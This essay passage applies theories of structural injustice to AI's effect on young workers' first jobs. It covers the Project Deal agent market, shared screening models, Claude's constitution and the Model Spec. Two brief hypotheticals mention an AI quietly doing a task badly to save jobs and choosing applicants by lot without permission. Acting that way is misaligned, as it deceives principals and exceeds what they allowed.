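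His argument that participation is not sufficient starts with the victims. The girls in the brothels take part in the trade, and so do garment workers who would lose their jobs if they complained. Carol Gould has objected that Young comes close to blaming such people for their own situation. Young replied that victims know most about the harm and that reforms often go wrong without them. That is true of many workers, and Gunnemyr notes that a union campaign improved conditions in Cambodia's garment factories. But Young's reply does not help a girl whose captors would beat her for speaking out. Telling her that she should do more, however kindly, would be asking for something she has no means of doing.

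He proposes two changes. The first excuses anyone who lacks a reasonable opportunity to act. The second treats everyone else's responsibility as a strong reason to act, though other obligations can outweigh it, as when a garment worker avoids the union because her children depend on her wage. He also suggests that participation matters only because participants usually meet some deeper condition: they help cause the injustice, are at fault for it, benefit from it, can do something about it, or belong to the same community as its victims.

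These changes improve the theory but make little difference to most of the parties in the case of the young workers, since nearly all of them take part in the labour market. The changes do matter for a graduate with two part-time jobs and a sick parent. Young could say only that the graduate may choose when to act, whereas Gunnemyr can say that she owes nothing for now.

### From a shared responsibility to a particular job

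Critics also complain that people cannot work out from Young's account what they should do. A payroll manager who learns that she shares responsibility for youth unemployment and should join in collective action may reasonably ask what specific steps to take.

In "What Is My Role in Changing the System?" (2018), Robin Zheng answers by starting with the roles people already have. Everyone is an employee, parent, neighbour, customer or citizen, usually several at once, and each role comes with expectations that leave some room for interpretation. Zheng calls a person's view of how best to fill a role their role-ideal. A recruiter who thinks that being good at her job means making sure the firm still has people who understand its work in ten years' time, rather than filling vacancies cheaply, would argue for keeping the trainee posts. If enough recruiters do so, expectations of the role change,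 which is itself a change in the structure. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, similarly argues that people have the power to transform structures because those structures make them the agents they are.

Wong likes the model but points out that some people contribute to an injustice by doing their job well. He adds that people should give a role less weight the more it helps reproduce an injustice, and more weight if it lets them reduce the injustice. Responsibility is greatest for those whose roles give them the most influence.

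The recruiter can use Wong's test only after someone has worked out what a role contributes, and for AI and youth hiring that is still in dispute. A consultant who helps firms automate their accounts may be closing a way into the profession, or may be keeping those firms in business and saving other jobs.

### Bringing blame back for the powerful

In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), McKeown argues that Young was too quick to treat everyone as blameless. She calls structural injustice pure if it results from many blameless actions and no one has the power to end it. She calls it avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and deliberate if they keep the structure in place because they gain from it.

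Sandy's story could belong to any of these types, depending on facts that Young leaves out. If builders were already putting up flats as fast as they could and the city had no money for more, the injustice would be pure. It would be avoidable if the council could have allowed more flats near the mall but never got round to it. It would be deliberate if a landlords' association had paid for a campaign against new building to keep rents high. Sandy's experience would be the same in each case, and so would the conduct of the agent who helped her. But in the avoidable and deliberate cases, the council or the association could be blamed, and ordinary participants would have the clearer task of putting pressure on it.

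Wong doubts that avoidable injustice usually justifies blame. A government that spends too little on retraining may have spent the money on other worthy things, and a firm may have no money to spare. This is a good defence for refusing to do something expensive, but a weak one when the action would cost almost nothing.

### Applying the theory to unemployment

Wong has done more than anyone else to apply Young's theory to people who lose work to new technology. He focuses on structural unemployment, which is joblessness caused by lasting changes in the economy rather than by a recession or the normal gap between jobs. He rejects three other views of it.

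One argument is that unemployment is natural. Economists call the unemployment that remains when the economy is running at full capacity the "natural rate", and governments cannot push it lower for long simply by spending more. Wong replies that the natural rate itself depends on choices about schools, tariffs and industries. He cites estimates that put the American rate between 4.5% and 5.5% over the past hundred years. Even that one-point difference amounts to 1.7 million people in a workforce of about 170 million.

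Wong blames neither unemployed workers nor their former employers. Some economists have said that unemployed people choose to stay out of work by refusing bad jobs. Wong answers that workers cannot control the pace of automation, and that many cannot afford to retrain or move. He also declines to blame employers, because a firm has no general duty to keep paying for work it no longer needs. He may go too far here, since that argument only covers ending employment, and a firm could still be to blame for misleading workers about their prospects.

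The remaining view is that unemployment is the government's problem. Mark Reiff holds that unemployment is unjust unless it would be unreasonable to expect the government to do more about it. Wong agrees that the state has a large part to play but thinks this view overlooks people with resources of their own. Personnel directors can offer internships or move staff to other posts, and teachers can prepare students for work that is hard to automate. Wong limits how much each person must give up, and the limit rises with wealth.

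His advice to teachers quickly became outdated. He cites a 2018 book that recommends creativity, mental flexibility and literacy in data and technology as protection against robots. Language models now do much routine data analysis, and a school that redesigned its courses in 2018 around a list of safe skills would have to redesign them again. Training inside a firm may work better, because the employer finds out first which skills it still needs.

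Wong's theory only partly fits the young workers. If high interest rates caused most of the fall in hiring, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argue, the problem is largely cyclical and falls outside his definition of structural unemployment. Many of the young people affected also have jobs, though not the ones they trained for. But Wong calls structural unemployment unjust because it deprives people of the means to develop their abilities, and that reason applies at least as well to someone who never got to start a career as to someone dismissed at fifty.

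### Applying it to AI

Work on AI governance has mostly used structural explanations to account for bias. Himmelreich and Lim discuss software that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The programmers need not have been prejudiced. They used spending as a measure of illness, and spending reflected where hospitals were, how doctors behaved and how much patients trusted them.

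Hiring software could reproduce a shortage of beginners in much the same way. If an employer trained it on the records of successful staff, nearly all of whom had experience, the software would rank experienced applicants higher, and next year's records would contain even fewer beginners.

Himmelreich and Lim also explain how someone can owe a remedy without deserving blame. A person who accidentally spills water on your laptop may have done nothing wrong, but should still pay for the repair. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but nobody knows who caused the loss of a traineeship or what it would cost to remedy, as they do with the laptop.

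They focus on race and gender, where the same groups have been at a disadvantage for generations. Age is different because everyone is young once, and a bad year for 22-year-olds may be followed by a good one. That is a reason to hesitate before calling the young workers' loss structural. This reason becomes less persuasive the longer the shortage lasts, because those who missed their start don't get another chance to start at that age.

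Buddeberg draws on Young and on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a responsibility for discovering common problems, discussing them and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. Apel's addition is valuable because it makes people responsible for assigning the work as well. The European Union's AI Office is one of Buddeberg's examples of an institution set up for such a purpose.

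Her own main concern is the people who label data for AI companies, often in East Africa and South-East Asia, on short contracts and for very low pay. Their conditions resemble those in the clothing factories Young described, but few AI users know these workers exist. She wants them to organise across borders, with support from campaigners and the law. She admits that the odds are poor, because AI companies have great influence over public debate and governments have been weakening laws that require firms to check their suppliers. But she argues that the duty to oppose an injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

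### One task for each party

We can now apply Young's guides to the shortage of first jobs. The evidence does not yet show how much of that shortage AI caused or how much of it is unjust, so the tasks below are ones worth doing even if interest rates turn out to be the main cause. The answers are judgements about typical members of each group, with many exceptions.

| Party | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability | Task |
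|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | High over products and usage data, none over hiring | High | Low, since they sell more when firms automate | Fair, within competition law | Publish figures every quarter, by occupation, on how often users hand tasks over |
| Employers | High over their own posts | Varies with the savings they make | Mixed, since they will need skilled staff later | High, through trade associations | Set up a shared training scheme |
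| Investors | High for large funds, low for individuals | High | Mixed, and greater for pension funds | Fair, through shareholder votes | Propose a vote on publishing entry-level hiring |
| Consumers | Very low individually | Some, through lower prices | Low, except for parents | Low, except through public bodies | Ask a council or university to favour suppliers that train beginners |
| Young workers | Low | Little so far | Highest | Low, because they are scattered | Pool records of applications and replies |
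| Unions | Fair where they bargain | Some, if members' jobs are safer | Divided | High | Put trainee places into the next pay agreement |
| Legislatures | Highest over the rules | Low | Depends on voters | High, with a procedure in place | Require large employers to report entry-level hiring |

Only the developers have records of how people use their products, so their task is to publish figures on that use. If every large developer published an index like Anthropic's, using the same categories, researchers could check whether the payroll study's findings about delegated tasks hold for products other than Claude. Each company can publish its own past figures without agreeing with the others on what to sell.

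Employers have the most direct power, but a firm that trains beginners may lose them to rivals that do not. A trade association can address this by asking each member to take, say, one trainee for every four experienced people it recruits from elsewhere. A firm that hires six bookkeepers a year from competitors and trains none would be asked to start training, while the garage in the invented town, which recruits nobody, would not. The members should not agree on what to pay the trainees, since competition law may treat that as wage-fixing.

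Large pension funds own shares in most big companies at once, so if each company relies on the others to train people, a fund eventually bears the losses from a shortage of skilled staff across all of them. It resembles the single owner of all ten firms in the automation model, who counted losses that each separate firm ignored. The fund also owns shares in AI companies, which gives it an opposing interest. A request for hiring figures is modest enough to suit both interests.

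Individual consumers can do very little by shopping differently, because no label shows which accountants train beginners. Institutions buy on a larger scale and can ask accountants whether they do. The campaign against sweatshops set a precedent. Young mentions that Milwaukee's council voted unanimously in April 2003 to buy clothing for city staff only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. Residents who pressed for that vote achieved more than they could have by changing their own clothing purchases.

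A young applicant learns almost nothing from one rejection. But if ten thousand applicants recorded where they applied, what the advertisement asked for and whether anyone replied, they would have evidence that neither employers nor economists have, such as how many "entry-level" posts require three years' experience. A college's graduate association could collect these records. Anyone struggling to pay the rent is excused, for Gunnemyr's reason.

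Unions show why interest and collective ability need separate columns. They are well organised, but most of their members already have jobs and may prefer a pay rise to more trainee places. A union that bargains for trainee places is acting partly for people who cannot yet vote in its elections. It also has a long-term interest in doing so, because if the trade takes in no beginners, the union will eventually have no members.

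The bill that Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in 2025 is a starting point for legislatures, but it relies on employers to say which job losses AI caused. Employers may not know the cause, and some have a motive to misstate it. A more reliable law would require employers to report only how many people they hire into their first job in each occupation, and leave researchers to work out the causes.

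### Which type of injustice is it?

To the extent that the young workers' loss is unjust, most of it up to 2026 looks pure in McKeown's sense, because no employer or developer could have ended it alone and hardly anyone knew of it in the early years. One part already looks avoidable, because legislatures have known since 2025 that the figures on entry-level hiring are poor. Better figures are cheap to collect, so Wong's defence of competing priorities does not help legislatures much. Any part of the loss caused by a tax rule that favours software over wages is also avoidable once legislators know about the effect and have a workable alternative.

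Results from elsewhere could make the whole case look more avoidable. Suppose one state introduced a simple grant for first jobs and its young people recovered most of the lost ground, while those in a similar neighbouring state did not. If the grant was affordable, legislators in the second state could no longer say that nothing could be done. If several well-run schemes like this failed, the case would look more like a pure structural injustice.

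A finding of deliberate injustice needs much stronger evidence. An investigator would have to find, for example, that a company with real influence over the rules lobbied against a reporting law to hide the effect on young workers, or fought to keep a tax advantage that it knew was closing off first jobs. Lobbying records and internal documents could show this, unlike payroll data. Showing that companies profit from hiring fewer beginners would not be enough, because people profit from many things they did nothing to bring about.

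If hiring of young people recovers as interest rates fall, and those who started late have caught up in pay and skills by thirty, the episode will look like a few bad years rather than a structural injustice. The payroll economists could test this by following the people who were 22 in 2023.

### When everyone is responsible and nobody acts

When theories like Young's fail in practice, it is typically because people accept a shared responsibility without settling who will do what. Suppose the invented town holds a conference on its missing traineeships. The ten employers, the college and the council sign a declaration that they share responsibility for young people's future and will work together to create opportunities. They all mean it, but the next September there are again no traineeships. Nobody has broken a promise, because the declaration gave no one a specific task.

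A reader can detect this failure long before September by checking whether the declaration states who will act, what they will do, by what date, and who will notice if they don't. This declaration states none of these. A sentence that covers all four would be "The council's education officer will count the trainee places by 1 May and report to the June meeting." Another sign is that the declaration would read just as well with any one signatory's name removed, because it gives no signatory a specific task.

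The failure is harder to spot when tasks exist but each depends on another. Employers may say they will train beginners once the government has a plan. The government wants better evidence from economists, who need usage data from developers, who want a law first so that their rivals have to publish too. Each position is reasonable, but together they keep anyone from acting. It helps to list what each party is waiting for and then look for a task that depends on nobody else. Of the tasks in the table, a developer can publish its figures and a legislature can pass a reporting law without waiting for anyone. The shared training scheme should not come first because it needs several firms to agree.

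A party can also complete its task without doing any good. Employers might report their hiring punctually for ten years while the number of first jobs keeps falling. Goodin's distinction between a duty and a responsibility matters here. The tasks are duties, and someone has to check whether they have produced the intended result and replace those that have not. For instance, they could check every two years whether the gap in young people's employment has narrowed.

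If nobody has assigned the tasks, Apel's principle implies that somebody should at least call a meeting to assign them. The legislature is the natural choice for a country and the council for the town, because both already have a procedure for making decisions and officials who can carry them out. Giving each task to a specific person with a deadline also answers Nussbaum's objection, because that person can be blamed for not doing it. An education officer who was due to count the traineeship places by 1 May and has not done so is to blame for that failure, though not for the shortage of traineeships.

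## What AI systems that serve individual users can and cannot prevent

Counting traineeships and publishing hiring figures are tasks for people. But AI systems take part in more and more of the decisions that could deprive young workers of their first jobs, so it would help if the systems themselves could prevent some of the harm. Much research on AI safety aims at alignment to a principal, meaning that a system reliably does what the person or organisation it acts for intends. If this research succeeded completely, no system would ever misread an instruction, deceive its principal or pursue an aim of its own.

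Some people can still lose out from the combined use of AI systems across a society. One principal may gain at another's expense. The systems may also harm people who are not their principals, such as staff whose employer automates their work. And one model may give millions of people the same answer, so that its mistakes repeatedly harm the same people.

This is easy to overlook because researchers use "alignment" for different ideals. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish between a system that does what we want and one that avoids creating or worsening bad social trends, and argue that progress towards one ideal can set back another. For example, a system that flawlessly plans a mass dismissal does what its user wants but may make a bad trend worse.

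### A market where some people had better agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market the company set up in December 2025, in which AI models did all the buying and selling. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system for a week without consulting anyone.

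The researchers ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants did not know until the end which market was real or how the four differed.

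The same item often sold in several markets, so the researchers could compare its prices. A seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. The mean price was $20.05, so each difference was about an eighth of that. Together, these differences mean an item cost about $5 more when only the seller had the stronger model than when only the buyer did. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

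In the real market, each person took part in between five and six deals on average. At roughly $2.50 a deal, having the weaker agent would cost someone about $14 over the week, not counting deals the agent failed to make.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Participants also saw and ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily occur by chance.

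The volunteers in this pilot study worked for the company that made both models. They traded small items with colleagues, using money they had been given, so they had little reason to check prices closely. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price estimates may also be too high, because the researchers could compare only completed deals, and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. The stronger model had no statistically significant effect on whether a given item sold. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model can win better terms from a weaker one, but weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

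A graduate who uses a free agent to negotiate her starting salary against a company's expensive one could be at a similar disadvantage. A 12% difference on a $40,000 salary would be $4,800 a year. Nobody knows whether the difference would be as large for salaries, since many employers have fixed pay scales and a graduate can ask her friends what they earn. But making both agents more loyal would not help her, because the employer's agent is already doing what the employer wants. She needs a better agent, or a published pay scale that leaves less to bargain over.

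### Forty support jobs

A manager might ask an AI system to plan the replacement of forty customer support staff, write the code for an automated service and draft the dismissal letters. The service would cost $10,000 a year for each $40,000-a-year post it replaces, saving the company $1.2 million a year. The request is lawful, and the manager is honest about its purpose. A system aligned to the manager would do all of this well, although the staff have no say in the conversation and, unlike either side in a salary negotiation, no one acting for them.

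A considerate human consultant might suggest dismissing nobody and automating each post only when the person in it leaves. If twelve people leave in a typical year, the company would save about $180,000 in the first year, because only six posts would be empty on average. The manager might accept the delay to avoid severance payments and a demoralised team.

However, a company that loses twelve people a year usually recruits twelve to replace them, and under this plan it would recruit none. The loss would therefore fall on a dozen strangers a year, who will never learn that the posts existed, instead of on forty people whom the manager knows. The American payroll records show the same pattern, with less hiring but no rise in departures. Support work is a common first job, so an AI system that tried to spare everyone it could identify would probably recommend a plan that leaves fewer jobs for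 beginners.

### Ten employers with one screening model

When many employers use the same model, harm can arise even if none of them cuts jobs. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 20% of them at the first screening. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same screening model with the same settings, all ten reject the same 200 people.

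| Employers sharing one model | Employers screening independently | Applicants rejected by all ten, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 0.0001 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 200 |

In every row, each employer rejects 200 applicants and the average applicant receives two rejections, so no employer could detect the problem from its own records. The number of people hired may not change either, because other applicants fill the vacancies. The harm is that the rejections all fall on the same people. If even one employer makes its own decisions, the number of people shut out falls from 200 to 40.

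Real employers are never fully independent, since many look for the same degrees and the same kind of experience. But a shared model can also make them all repeat its mistakes. In "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that sharing a model can leave employers worse off as a group, even if the model is more accurate than any of their own methods. After the first employer hires the top-ranked candidate, the next has to choose from the same ranking, with the same errors. An independent assessment might have found a good candidate whom the model underrated.

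Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in commercial AI services that recognise speech, images and text. They found that some people's data was misinterpreted by every available service, and that improvements in the services' overall accuracy rarely reduced this problem. They did not study hiring, but Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) included a test of CV screening in their comparison of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Ten employers who buy ten different models may therefore get far fewer than ten independent assessments of an applicant.

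Shared screening also has some benefits. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2024) found in a mathematical model that it gives more applicants their first choice of employer, because an applicant whom one employer rates highly gets offers from all of them and can pick. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send more applications. Neither benefit helps an applicant whom the screening model underrates.

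Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) that one employer's arbitrary rejection need not wrong anybody, but that the same arbitrary rule becomes a serious moral problem when it shuts someone out of a large part of the job market. A US lawsuit shows how this might reach the courts. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and that they rejected him every time. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his claim of discrimination against older applicants to go ahead on behalf of others in the same position. Workday denies the claim.

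### Weighing harm to people outside the conversation

An obvious remedy is to build AI systems that take other people's losses into account. The two best-known documents on how developers want their models to behave both partly adopt this approach. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests Claude should still consider. Financial and societal harm both count against an action. How much a harm counts depends partly on how likely and severe it is, how many people it affects, whether Claude would cause it directly, and whether it would happen without Claude's help.

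The loss of forty support jobs scores fairly low on most of these factors. Some loss is nearly certain, but it is rarely catastrophic and directly affects only forty people. Claude would be assisting with a manager's decision, and another product could probably do the same work. The project's economic value weighs in favor of helping, as does the constitution's guidance to respect a business's reasonable decisions about its own products. On the natural reading, Claude should help and may point out the consequences.

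Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude, in its constitution, to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. But contractors do not write those codes, and no legislature has written one that limits how many support jobs a company may cut. The constitution is much stricter about illegitimate seizures of power. It says Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure needs and refuse to take part, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A company that cuts its costs lawfully and openly is not seizing power in this sense.

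OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and the value of care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Both phrases could cover the forty staff. But the Spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and users direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI and each application's developers set.

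The new wording of OpenAI's Model Spec may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practical effects. The October 2025 version, which OpenAI (2025) published as guidance for all its products, already listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), benefiting humanity is not a goal that models should pursue autonomously.

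There are good reasons for this restraint. A system that receives the manager's request lacks information about how soon the forty will find other work, whether the company would fail without the savings, and what customers will gain. Asking the manager would not settle most of this, because the manager doesn't know either. Askell and Carlsmith mention similar limits when they discuss whether Claude should act on evidence of fraud. Claude often lacks context, cannot always check what people tell it, and may repeat the same error across many conversations. They want it to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

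Even a well-informed refusal might achieve little because, as with the bank that wanted to replace 40 clerks, it helps only if the next supplier is slower, worse or more expensive. A refusal would also make the model's developer an unelected regulator of employment, applying a rule that employers and staff had no part in making.

A system can still tell the manager things that are useful to both the company and others. Suppose the company promotes most of its technical staff from the support team. If it automates all forty posts, it will have nobody to promote in three years' time. Keeping four posts for beginners would reduce the yearly savings by $120,000, and the manager may think that a reasonable price. A system that points this out is serving its principal well, and the manager still makes the decision. (The constitution would not allow Claude to protect jobs by secretly doing the work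 badly, since Claude has to be open about any part of a task that it declines to do.)

### Treating one reply as ten thousand

Millions of people use the same model, so a reply to one of them is in effect a reply to everyone who sends a similar request. For requests that could be dangerous, the constitution recommends imagining all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be the best policy for the whole group. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident, so a helpful answer is the better policy even though a few may have worse motives.

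This method deals with a mixture of good and bad intentions, but the managers who want to automate support work all have ordinary ones. The problem is how many of them there are. If 10,000 managers each ask for help replacing forty people, the requests add up to 400,000 jobs.

Adding up the requests multiplies the benefits by 10,000 as well as the harms, so it does not automatically change the verdict. It matters when the harm to each person grows with the number of people affected. Forty support workers who lose their jobs in a large city may find similar work within two months. If 400,000 lose theirs in the same year, they will compete for the remaining jobs, and many will take much longer to find one. Each manager's estimate of the harm could therefore be reasonable if only one company made the cuts, but far too low if all of them did.

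Suppose the developer therefore trains its model to refuse all 10,000 requests. If 95% of the managers switch to another product, 9,500 companies automate anyway and 500 give up. The policy preserves 20,000 of the 400,000 jobs for as long as those 500 companies find no alternative. That effect is real but too small to solve youth unemployment, and the 500 companies and their customers lose whatever they would have gained from automating. If every developer adopted the policy, nearly all the jobs might remain, but an agreement among competitors to refuse such work would raise problems under competition law.

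A model in a single conversation cannot count how many other managers are asking for the same thing, but its developer can. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines partly because the company can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. A developer that noticed a surge in requests to replace beginners could issue a guideline about such requests. But the company would decide whether to do so, and it earns money when its customers automate.

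In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) recommend examining such decisions. They argue that alignment research focuses mostly on individuals and too little on the organisations that choose which values a model reproduces. An outsider should be able to find out, for example, whether a developer gives little weight to job losses for a considered moral reason or because its largest customers would object if it gave them more.

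Treating a reply as a policy works much better for correlated answers. Suppose 100,000 students ask the same model what to study instead of bookkeeping, and it tells each of them that nursing has the best prospects. If they all follow the advice and there are only 20,000 openings for new nurses, four out of five will be disappointed. Advice that would have been good for any one student is bad because all of them receive it.

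A model that causes crowding by suggesting the same occupation to many students can reduce it without refusing any request. If there are four other occupations with 20,000 openings each and similar prospects, the model could suggest different ones according to each student's interests. It could also warn students that many others are getting the same suggestion. The model doesn't need authority over the labour market to do this, since each student gets better advice than before. The constitution supports this kind of care because Askell and Carlsmith worry that a system talking to so many people could make people's views too uniform.

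If nursing is by far the best choice for a particular student, however, sending her elsewhere to leave room for others would give her worse advice than she asked for. The same limit applies to screening. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that decisions that use machine learning to allocate scarce opportunities should include some randomness. When a screening model cannot tell which of fifty borderline applicants is best, each employer could choose among them by lot and lose almost nothing, and the same people would no longer be rejected every time. But choosing by lot between a strong applicant and a weak one would be a real sacrifice for the employer, and a model that did this without permission would no longer be aligned to its principal.

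### Principles from a fair procedure

Society, rather than a developer or a model, could decide how much weight AI systems should give to people outside the conversation. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose something like this in "A matter of principle?" (2025). They argue that aligning a system with its user's intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, is not enough, because neither standard justifies the system's conduct to everyone it affects. Because people in a free society also disagree deeply about what is valuable, Gabriel and Keeling think AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process. People can accept such principles even if they would have chosen different ones.

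On this view, the forty support workers have a claim to consideration even though the system does not act for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an earlier report by Gabriel, Keeling and many colleagues, describes alignment as a relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On that account, a system is misaligned if it unduly favours its user at society's expense, even if it faithfully follows the user's instructions.

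In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a small trial of a procedure like this. They invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI model, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The participants considered a chatbot's general conduct, such as whether it should be impartial, not mass dismissals. An assembly on employment would have a harder task, because it would need evidence from economists and would have to hear from employers, people with jobs and people looking for their first one. It might decide, for example, that an AI system may help an employer automate any post but must always include an option that keeps some places for beginners.

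Such an assembly could take months to collect evidence that no model has during a conversation. Its rule would also have an authority that a developer's own guideline lacks. But if only one developer followed the rule, employers who disliked it could switch to another product. To change the total, the rule would have to bind all developers, and an assembly that can bind them all is close to a legislature. The models would then be like Askell and Carlsmith's contractor, following a code that someone else had the right to make.

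Großmann finds this proposal more plausible than the assumption that there is one correct set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. But people who disagree about values often accept the same voting system, so the second problem may be easier to solve.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that even if a fair process settles whose interests count, the system may still work towards an imperfect measure of what people agreed on, and outsiders may be unable to check this. For example, developers might measure "places for beginners" by job titles, and employers could then relabel experienced posts as junior ones. LaCroix also doubts that any real process can be completely fair, since some participants will always have more power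 and expertise than others. AI companies, for instance, would know far more than the support workers about what their models can do.

### Do faithful agents add up to a good outcome?

These examples raise a more general question, which Großmann frames as whether alignment composes. A property composes if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. If every brick in a wall is red, for example, the wall is red. But while one spectator at a match can see better by standing up, the group does not see better if everyone stands. Großmann argues that alignment does not compose either, so it has to be established again at each level, for single systems, for groups of systems, and for a society in which people and institutions react to them.

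Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organisations made up of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but performed worse when judged by the constitution's ethical principles. He concedes that neither this study nor the others he cites shows that the individual systems were perfectly aligned to begin with. Better individual alignment might therefore have prevented the problem.

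Job applications are a clearer example. Großmann observes that many institutions rely on the effort of sending them something to limit how much they receive, and that AI removes this protection. Suppose 1,000 graduates apply for 500 openings and each sends ten applications, so an employer receives twenty per opening. If each graduate instead uses an AI agent to send 200, the employer receives 400 per opening. Every agent has done what its graduate wanted, but there are still only 500 jobs. The employer can no longer read all the applications, so it buys a screening model, quite possibly the one its competitors use.

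LaCroix reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks it makes no sense to call a complex system simply "aligned", because it can be well aligned relative to one person and badly aligned relative to another. The support system is aligned relative to the manager and misaligned relative to the forty staff. He expects alignment to get harder as models become more general, are used in more settings, and affect people with more varied interests. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has one well-defined task and few people have a direct stake in it.

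Both are right that perfect obedience to individual principals does not guarantee a good result for everyone, but this is also true of human assistants. If each of the ten employers in the invented town had a perfectly loyal human assistant, there would still be no traineeships, and no one would say that the assistants had failed. AI makes the problem worse because it makes many actions easier and gives many people the same assistant. Still, a fall in youth employment does not make every AI system misaligned. Großmann himself warns that "misalignment" explains nothing if people apply it to any bad outcome after the fact.

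Some writers expect capable AI agents to help weaker parties. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain to reach an efficient solution to problems such as noise or smoke, provided there are no transaction costs. In practice, bargaining takes time, skill and often a lawyer. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in "Coasean Bargaining at Scale" (2025) that AI agents could remove much of this burden by giving everyone a negotiator, including people who now have no realistic way to bargain.

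Project Deal gives this view some support. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices than the others, once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. A shy graduate might do as well as a confident one if everyone had an equally good agent. However, Anthropic notes another study in which people's instructions and backgrounds did affect how well their agents performed. The mixed markets also show the effects of some people having better agents than others.

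Giving everyone an equally capable agent would not help everyone. The dozen people who would have been hired each year to replace departing support staff cannot send an agent to negotiate, because nobody knows who they are. Equally capable agents also would not solve the problem of correlated answers if most people's agents ran on the same model.

Even people with excellent agents need something to bargain with. Suppose one of the forty support workers would lose $20,000 in the year after her dismissal, while the company would save $30,000 by automating her post. Her agent can offer a pay cut, but it would have to be $30,000 to match the savings from automation, which is more than she would lose by leaving. So the company dismisses her and pays her nothing. Now suppose the law entitles her to a year's notice. The same agent could sell that right to the company for between $20,000 and $30,000.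 The company would still automate the post, but she would be no worse off.

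## Deciding who pays and by what means

A right to a year's notice would make the support worker's employer pay for much of what she loses. A legislature could instead charge the AI developer, shareholders or taxpayers. Only a legislature can make such a rule, but it need not use its own budget. The council in the invented town, for example, could arrange extra college seats and have the employers pay for them.

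Philosophers have discussed this question most thoroughly for climate change, another harm that many people cause without meaning to. They mainly defend three principles for who should pay: those who contributed to the harm, those who benefited from it, or those who can best afford it.

### Contribution, benefit and ability to pay

The contributor principle divides the cost according to how much each party added to the harm. Henry Shue defended it in 1999 on grounds of fairness, arguing that people who gain by imposing costs on others without their consent should accept an extra burden to restore equality. Charging contributors also gives them a reason to do less harm in future. Simon Caney objected in 2005 that some contributors could not have known what they were doing and others are too poor to pay. An employer that closed a traineeship in spring 2023 could make the first objection, and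 the garage could say that it can't afford to pay.

A defender might reply that the employer saved a wage, so it is fair to ask for part of that back even if the employer knew nothing. But this reply appeals to what the employer gained rather than what it contributed, and gain is the reason for paying under the beneficiary principle. Daniel Butt defends this principle in "On Benefiting from Injustice" (2007). He argues that someone who sincerely thinks an act was wrong should want its effects undone, so she cannot consistently keep what it brought her while its victims have no other remedy, even if she never asked for the benefit.

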